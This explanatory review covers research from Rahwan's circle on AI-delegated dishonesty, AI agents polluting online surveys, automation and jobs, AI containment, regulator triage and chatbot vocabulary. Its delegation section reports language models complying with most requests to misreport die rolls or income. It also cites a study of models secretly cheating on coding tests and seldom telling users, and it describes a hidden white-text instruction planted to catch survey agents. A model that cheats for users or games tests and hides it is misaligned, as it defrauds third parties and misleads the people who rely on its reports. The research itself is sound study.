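The judgment on advisers was based on one of Köbis's own experiments, which he and his colleagues later repeated in a simpler form. Both versions use the die-roll task, a standard method in behavioral economics. Participants roll a die in private and report the number, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a person who reports a six actually rolled one. In a large group, however, honest reports of a fair die should average about 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied, but not which ones.

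In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) ran the later version with 1,817 participants. Those who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, while honest reports would be expected to average 3.5. A person who always claims a six reports 2.5 more, on average, than an honest person. If every liar did this, about 19 percent of the group would have been lying, and about a third of all reports would have been sixes. Only 21 percent of reports were sixes, so many of the liars probably reported a four or a five.

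To produce the advice, the researchers offered 367 other people a chance of a bonus for persuading readers either to report honestly or to report a six. They then trained GPT-J, a small open language model, on these texts to write both kinds of advice. Dishonest advice raised the average report to 4.59 when GPT-J had written it and 4.58 when a person had. With honest advice, the averages were 4.00 and 3.92, no different from the average without advice. Participants who were told that an AI had written the dishonest advice still reported an average of 4.61. When the researchers withheld the source and asked people to guess it, 401 of 803 were right, about what chance would give.

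The match between human and machine advice is less striking given that GPT-J had learned from the human texts in the same experiment and the researchers had screened out incoherent advice of both kinds. The finding on disclosure is more useful, because laws such as the EU's AI Act require chatbots to identify themselves. The earlier version, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), also reported this finding. It used the older model GPT-2 and paid pairs of participants only if their reports matched. In that version, dishonest AI advice raised the average report from 4.22 to 4.99.

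### Letting a machine do the lying

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied delegation to AI in their largest project, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), published in *Nature*. This Rahwan is Zoe Rahwan, a researcher at the same Max Planck institute; Iyad Rahwan and Bonnefon supervised the work. The project consists of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

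In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so a participant earned 35 cents for reporting honestly and 60 for reporting ten sixes. The researchers could check each person's reports, unlike in the private version of the task. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to report for them.

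| Who reported, and how | What counted as honest | Share honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| A program, following a rule for each number | Every rule matched the roll | about 75% |
| A program, trained on one of three example datasets | Choosing the accurate dataset | about 50% |
| A program, given a goal on a dial | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | about 15% |

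A second study of 801 people made delegation optional. About half delegated, whichever interface they had, and their honesty was much the same as in the first study. Köbis and his co-authors explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial toward profit lets people cheat without spelling out the lie, as they would have to do in a rule that reports every roll of one as a six.

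The 15 percent figure should be interpreted carefully because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accurate end, as honest. A participant who moved the dial by a single notch counted as a partial cheat, though this is arguably a milder act than misreporting a roll. The main results held when the team analyzed the size of the reports instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The problem also doesn't affect the figures for full cheating. Between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in the dial group chose maximum profit, which is at least a quarter of the whole group. Only about 5 percent of those who reported for themselves cheated at all.

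In one of the later studies, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human delegate and a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and participants asked for no more of it from the chatbot than from the human. Another 975 people acted as human delegates and could earn a bonus by following their instructions. When the instructions called for full cheating, 42 percent of the humans obeyed, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of delegate the instructions written for the other.

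The team then replaced the dice task with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and had to declare their income knowing that 35 percent of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than human delegates, telling machines to declare 83 percent of income on average and humans 85 percent. When told to declare nothing, 26 percent of human delegates complied, while GPT-4 complied in 61 percent of runs.

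In the tax experiment, people and GPT-4 were equally likely, at 35 percent, to declare all the income when asked to declare none. Most of the other people declared part of it, while GPT-4 otherwise almost always declared nothing. In this version, human delegates therefore limited the cheating mainly by declaring some of the income, which complicates the picture of principled humans and compliant machines.

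Köbis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without any added warning, Llama carried out 79 percent of the full-cheating requests in the die-roll task, and the other three models carried out 98 percent. (GPT-4's figure differs slightly from the earlier one because the team sampled its answers differently.)

They then tried three warnings: a reminder of general principles of fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban ("You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"). They tested each warning in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model, and at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations. In the die-roll task, the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the ban was at the end of the user's message.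 The ban in that position also worked best in the tax task. This is a problem for developers, who would have to foresee every kind of fraud and attach a separate prohibition to each request.

### Newer models

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on 2026 models. The closest recent work, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), examines cheating that nobody requested. It gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Three models cheated in 264 runs in total and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of them. What models said they would do in written dilemmas poorly predicted what they did, though the comparison covered only five models and used different tasks.

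By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in Sumer Vaid's experiments even after seeing a cheat succeed. Neither result shows how a current model would respond to a user who asks it to lie on a tax return. The 98 percent figure should be read as a measurement of particular models. The finding about vague interfaces is about people, so it should stay valid for longer.

### From 25 cents to fraud

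The most a participant could gain by lying about the ten rolls was 25 cents, and no identifiable person lost by it. Köbis and his co-authors argue in response that cheating on the die-roll task correlates with fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling outside the laboratory. They chose the tax game partly because cheating in it also correlates with dishonesty outside the laboratory, and because it costs a charity money.

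This is a reasonable defense of the task as a measure of honesty, but a weaker one of the interface effect, because those outside studies concerned people acting for themselves. They do not show that a dial would tempt a company accountant as it tempted participants playing for cents. Real fraud also carries a risk of punishment, and the authors concede that instructing a machine may leave more evidence than speaking to a colleague. GPT-4's lower compliance on taxes suggests that models, too, may comply less often when a request more closely resembles a familiar crime.

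The authors also cite real cases, including a rent-setting algorithm whose maker the US Justice Department sued for price-fixing. The case shows that a program with a broad profit goal can lead to a lawsuit, but not that its customers would have behaved better with a different interface. Their argument about volume depends less on the experiments. If delegation becomes easy and common, and machines refuse less often than people, dishonest acts could multiply even if nobody becomes more willing to ask for them.

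### Participants who may not be people

Participants in these experiments were recruited online, mostly through the platform Prolific. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the Berlin center, describes three ways that language models threaten this method. Participants may use a language model for part of a study, hand the whole study to an AI agent, or behave differently because they suspect that others are doing so. *Nature Communications* published the paper in 2026. Raluca Rilla also worked on the delegation study, and Iyad Rahwan co-authored both papers.

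In one of the center's pilot studies, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of the answers plainly came from a chatbot, but people paste for other reasons too, so the figure suggests a problem without measuring how many cheated. In the main study, the team blocked pasting, and 4.7 percent of participants tried to copy or paste. The team also hid an instruction in white text that only software would detect, and 1.6 percent of participants followed it by writing "hazelnut". Several participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

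In a follow-up, *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested how easily agents could complete a survey. They had nine combinations of model and software take it 40 times each and compared the results with answers from 3,242 people. No single check caught every agent, but written answers were the most useful for detecting them. Three of the nine combinations ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and another cost about four cents per survey, while human participants had received £0.75.

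The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes researchers who see careless people, rather than agents, as the main problem. It cites studies from 2018 to 2023, which predate today's agents, but Rilla and colleagues agree that estimates of how many agents take part remain low on most platforms.

Careless answers and chatbot use could both hide dishonesty in the die-roll experiments. A participant who picks numbers at random averages 3.5, the same as an honest one. If some of the "human" delegates had passed their instructions to a chatbot, the human compliance rate would have moved closer to the machine's, and the true gap would be wider than the published one. The advice experiments predate the spread of chatbots, so they are fairly safe. Chatbot use is a risk for future studies of this kind, and it is hard to detect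 in the plain die-roll task, which collects only numbers and not the written answers that best expose an agent.

### What Köbis recommends

Köbis moved to the University of Duisburg-Essen in 2023, according to the university alliance UA Ruhr. He holds the chair of Human Understanding of Algorithms and Machines there and remains affiliated with the Berlin center. In RC Trust's *AI ethics begins with human behavior* (2026), he argues that AI ethics must include both how to design systems and how people "interpret, follow, or resist" what they suggest. He is co-editing a special issue of *Computers in Human Behavior* on that theme.

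Köbis gives his most concrete advice to designers in the delegation study. He and his co-authors advise against interfaces that let users claim not to know how the machine will interpret their instructions. They also recommend always letting people do a task themselves, perhaps as the default. In both the die-roll and tax studies, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. On regulation they are vaguer, calling for oversight that combines technical, social and legal safeguards. His experiments on advice, however, are evidence against relying on disclosure alone.

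Iyad Rahwan treats the long-run effects of delegation as unsettled. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda he co-wrote, lists as an open question whether delegation makes people more or less honest and cooperative. The delegation study cites work from 2022 in which delegating to artificial agents made people more prosocial in a game about a shared risk.

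Ao and Wu (2026), two economists who build on Köbis's work, suggest in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that safeguards could backfire over time. They model a prisoner's dilemma in which each player acts through an AI that the other can see. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who like cooperating with anyone who cooperates in return.

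In an invented example, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual betrayal pays 1, and betraying a cooperator pays 5 and leaves the victim with 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3, or 6 in all. Without AI, they cooperate only if they think the other player is at least 50 percent likely to do so, so if they make up 40 percent of the population, everybody betrays. A moral AI lets them prove that they will cooperate. Other conditional cooperators then cooperate too, but selfish players see the same proof and betray them for 5. Ao and Wu assume that the type earning more money spreads, so the share of conditional cooperators in this example would shrink toward one in six. At that point, a one-in-six chance of 6 is worth the same as the 1 from mutual betrayal, and nobody has a reason to choose the moral AI.

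The model contains no data, and it assumes that people cannot leave a bad partner. When Ao and Wu drop that assumption, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not.

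## Studies of existing data: Frank, Obradovich and Cebrian

Rahwan's collaborators have used existing records, such as unemployment claims, weather data and podcasts, to study questions too large for an experiment. Nobody can, for example, give chatbots to only a random half of a country's employers. The records cover millions of people in their ordinary lives, where many things change at once, so researchers have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened in the same months.

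### Small cities and automation

Morgan Frank began by asking which US cities automation would affect most. In *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, Frank, Sun and colleagues (2017), including Rahwan and Cebrian, took each occupation's share of employment in each of 380 metropolitan areas in 2014. They multiplied it by the probability that computers could take over that occupation, as estimated by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. The sum of these products is the city's "expected job impact". If half of a town's workers had jobs with a 90 percent probability and the other half had jobs with a 30 percent probability, its expected job impact would be 60 percent.

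The expected impact of automation was lower in larger cities, with a correlation of −0.53 between impact and city size. A city ten times larger scored only about 3 percentage points lower. With more cautious probabilities from an OECD study by Arntz and co-authors, the correlation weakened to −0.26 and the difference shrank to about 1 point. Small cities have proportionally more cashiers, whose jobs Frey and Osborne thought easy to automate, and large ones have proportionally more software developers, mathematicians and chemists, whose jobs they thought hard to automate.

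"Impact" here includes changes to jobs as well as job losses. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who did different work.

Frank and colleagues calculated that the probabilities would have to be wrong by more than 50 percent for the pattern to disappear. Ideas about which jobs are exposed have since changed by about that much. The measure of exposure to language models that Frank now uses ranks computer and mathematical occupations at the top and construction at the bottom. Repeating the calculation with these scores would probably show large cities as more exposed.

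### Do exposure scores predict unemployment?

Frank later tested such scores against what happened to workers. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) used monthly records from every US state's unemployment insurance office for 2010 to 2020. These records count people who lost a job and claimed benefits, by their last occupation. Employment totals can hide disruption, because a bank's total stays the same if it dismisses some tellers and hires as many others with different skills.

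Combining these counts with employment figures gives "unemployment risk", roughly the chance that a worker in a given occupation, state and month receives benefits. If a state has 100,000 construction workers and 3,000 people on benefits whose last job was in construction, the risk is about 3 percent.

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023) gave the detailed results in a preprint of the same title. The table shows how much of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months each model explains.

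| What the model includes | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's score | 0.1% |
| A score for computer use at work | 1.3% |
| Arntz and co-authors' score, the best single one | 10.7% |
| All the exposure scores together | 29.1% |
| Skills, education, state, year and month, with no exposure scores | 57.9% |
| The same, plus all the exposure scores | 76.2% |

The score used in the finding on small cities therefore explained almost nothing about unemployment in that decade, although Frey and Osborne were looking further ahead. The scores were also inconsistent with one another.

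Frank and colleagues infer from the last two rows that each score captures a different aspect of exposure and that technology substantially influences unemployment. But the insurance records sort workers into only 22 broad occupational groups, and the controls include no separate term for each group. A dozen scores could therefore improve the fit just by distinguishing construction workers from office clerks, even if technology isn't the reason those groups lose jobs at different rates. Most of the scores also describe older technology, such as office computers and robots, and the data end two years before ChatGPT. The paper's advice against forecasting job losses from a single score, as government bodies and think tanks had done, is better supported, because no single score was good enough for that.

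### Before ChatGPT

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a bad natural experiment for studying jobs. A natural experiment is an outside event that lets researchers compare before and after. Frank is now at Case Western Reserve University and is also affiliated with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute.

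The paper's first dataset extends the insurance records to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a 20 to 80 percent lower risk of unemployment than other workers. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed occupations, risk started rising months before ChatGPT came out and leveled off afterward. In Alaska, California and Washington, however, computer and mathematical workers' risk rose after the launch.

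The authors then tested the role of interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. A model that ignores interest rates shows a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's launch. Once the model lets interest rates affect exposed occupations differently from others, the launch adds almost nothing.

New graduates often have no previous job to claim unemployment insurance for, so most are missing from the claims data. The team instead used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, supplied by the data company Revelio Labs, to study them. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were underrepresented in jobs highly exposed to AI compared with earlier classes, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so the problem was wider than AI exposure.

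The third dataset consists of three million university syllabi, which show how much a graduate's courses covered tasks that language models can do. Frank and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's launch, graduates who had studied these skills had shorter job searches and higher first-job pay in highly exposed occupations, the opposite of what would be expected if ChatGPT had made the skills worthless.

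The result on pay is weaker than it sounds. In occupations one standard deviation more exposed than average, the paper's coefficients imply that graduates with one standard deviation more exposed coursework earned 0.020 standard deviations less than their peers before the launch and 0.005 less after it. The penalty nearly disappeared, but it did not become a bonus. The extra pay for entering a more exposed occupation also shrank by about 70 percent. The salaries are Revelio's estimates, based on details such as job title and employer, and the latest syllabi date from 2017.

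### What timing can show about cause

In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published the most prominent opposing evidence. Using payroll records through mid-2026, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. According to Frank and colleagues' summary, employers were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The gap remained when the Stanford team excluded technology firms and adjusted for interest rates and remote work.

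The two results conflict less than their headlines suggest. A young person whom nobody hires rarely appears in unemployment insurance records, and Frank's LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024. Neither source would show a fall in hiring during 2025 and 2026.

Frank and his co-authors offer two ways to reconcile the findings. First, they say the Stanford gap widened gradually instead of opening in November 2022, which fits an earlier start but fits the gradual spread of AI just as well. Second, they note that the gap shrinks when the analysis controls for education, as it would if graduates in general were struggling. This argument is better, but graduates are concentrated in exposed jobs, so controlling for education could also remove some of AI's real effect.

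ChatGPT cannot have started a decline that began before it existed, but it could have contributed to the decline later. Suppose that higher interest rates eliminated a tenth of an occupation's jobs in 2022 and chatbots eliminated another tenth in 2025. The decline would have begun before ChatGPT, but AI would still be responsible for about half of it. The leveling-off after the launch leaves a similar doubt, since unemployment risk might have fallen back if chatbots had not arrived.

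An early start doesn't show what the real cause was, either. Besides interest rates, Frank and colleagues list three other possible causes: the end of the pandemic hiring boom, a 2022 tax change that made software developers more expensive to employ, and the shift to remote work. They say they cannot choose among these. Their interest-rate test is also not decisive, because rates rose over much the same period in which chatbots spread.

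Other evidence is divided. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that advertisements for exposed jobs started falling before ChatGPT, at similar rates for junior and senior posts. Another study compared firms that advertised for generative-AI specialists with firms that did not, and found that junior employment at the first group fell behind from 2023. The second design is closer to what is needed, because it links firms' adoption of AI to their later hiring.

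Frank's paper makes a strong case against dating AI's effect on jobs from November 2022, but its case that AI did little harm to young workers by 2026 is weaker. Frank and his coauthors worry that wrongly blaming AI could lead governments to prepare for displacement by technology while neglecting interest rates and taxes, and lead students to avoid writing and coding courses that would still have helped them.

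### Obradovich on weather and culture

Nick Obradovich co-wrote the 2019 paper, but most of his research is on how the environment affects people's minds and behavior rather than on AI. In 2024 the Laureate Institute for Brain Research's *Nick Obradovich, Ph.D* page listed him as chief scientist for environmental mental health.

One of his studies compared weather with the mental health of two million US residents between 2002 and 2012. According to the review *The impacts of climate change on occupational health and work*, psychological distress was greater in months hotter than 30°C and after natural disasters. As a natural experiment, weather has an advantage over the release of ChatGPT because it varies by place and month, so researchers can make many comparisons instead of a single before-and-after one.

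Obradovich also worked with Rahwan on measuring culture from Facebook data. That project studies people rather than the platform. Like machine behaviour research, both projects use large datasets, but neither studies how an AI system acts.

### Cebrian on what nobody can check

Manuel Cebrian was a senior scientist at the Spanish National Research Council when he died on March 31, 2026, at 45, according to Online Tribute's *Manuel Cebrian* (2026). At MIT he was on the team that won a 2009 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency to find ten weather balloons. The team found them by recruiting volunteers through social media. He later led a research group at Rahwan's Berlin center, and joined the Spanish government's advisory board on AI in 2020.

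Cebrian's 2021 paper with Rahwan, which had circulated since 2016, proved that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it is harmless. The proof covers phone apps as much as superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, yet engineers do verify particular programs, including ones that schedule trains. In the 2016 version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues reply that verification works only on highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. This may be true, but it is a judgment about engineering that the theorem does not establish.

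Their definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires a control that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. A cautious checker could approve only programs it can prove safe and block all others, including many harmless ones. The theorem does not rule out such a checker, and a regulator might reasonably settle for one.

### Which reports should a regulator read first?

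Cebrian's later work on regulation starts from the problem of limited staff time. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) expect regulators to receive more reports of AI faults than they can investigate. The OECD's monitor recorded about 20 AI incidents a month in 2018 and 844 in its peak month in early 2024.

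The study simulated a regulator that could handle half its incoming work. Each month it received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organized public testing and 5 from experts. It could take reports in order of arrival, pick them at random, take the most serious first, or balance seriousness against variety. Seriousness was calculated by multiplying how easily someone could run into the fault by the damage it could do. A common fault with 0.8 for ease and 100 for damage would score 80 and rank below a rare one with 0.2 and 1,000, which would score 200.

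Over 100 simulations of each policy, the average potential damage of the reports handled was 559 when the regulator took the most serious first and 458 when it also sought variety. The average was 205 when it chose reports at random and 181 when it took them in order of arrival. When people could respond to how the regulator treated them, experts sent more reports because theirs got attention, while users and public testers sent fewer, and neglected problems such as poor content moderation returned.

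Much of this follows from the assumptions, because the authors gave expert reports higher damage scores from the start. A policy that ranks by damage was therefore bound to favor experts. The feedback result is a useful warning about a mechanism, but a regulator can't use the simulation to estimate how strong that mechanism would be.

Cebrian and colleagues also applied two of the policies to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. Taking the most serious cases first meant handling the higher-cost ones early and leaving the lower-cost ones for later. This result was almost guaranteed, because they calculated both cost and damage from the same toxicity scores. Nobody had filed these conversations as reports, so the study could not test whether neglected users stop reporting.

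### Chatbot words in human speech

ChatGPT's launch may be a better natural experiment for language than for jobs, because a rise in interest rates can affect hiring but would not lead people to say "delve" more often. Researchers at the Berlin center, including Rahwan, used the launch to study whether people have begun to speak like chatbots (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*). They first found a rise in words characteristic of ChatGPT in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. But speakers often write such talks in advance and may have used ChatGPT to help with the script, so the July 2026 version of the paper relies mainly on podcasts.

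To find the words that GPT models favor, the team had the models edit texts that people had written before ChatGPT and counted which words became more common. "Delve" came at or near the top, along with "showcase" and "intricacies". The team then transcribed podcasts and used software to select unscripted conversations, which left 824,634 episodes.

They estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids. They chose the mix to match the word's trend before the launch. Between 13 and 18 months after the launch, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology episodes than estimated, with a margin of error from 22 to 63 percent. The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts and only 9 percent in a general sample, while use fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words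 that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was firm for only 13 of them.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15 percent below the estimate in science and technology and 35 percent below it in the general sample. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Use of "boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, remained elevated.

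The words might already have been spreading, with ChatGPT only reflecting the trend, so Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier, false launch dates. They found no comparable rise. New subjects of conversation account for words such as "prompt" and "vaccine", but "meticulous" isn't tied to any particular subject. Scripted speech is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the software that picked out unscripted speech was right only about 90 percent of the time.

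The team also could not tell from the podcasts where a speaker got a word, so it ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

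This shows that a chatbot can change someone's choice of words for at least a few minutes. The effect was about as large as in studies of people copying one another's words in conversation. The podcasters could have learned "delve" from ChatGPT, from articles written with it, or from other people who had already picked it up. Yakura and his co-authors connect the finding to "machine culture" and worry that a few companies could influence how everyone speaks. They suggest that ways of thinking might spread in the same way, but they measured only words.
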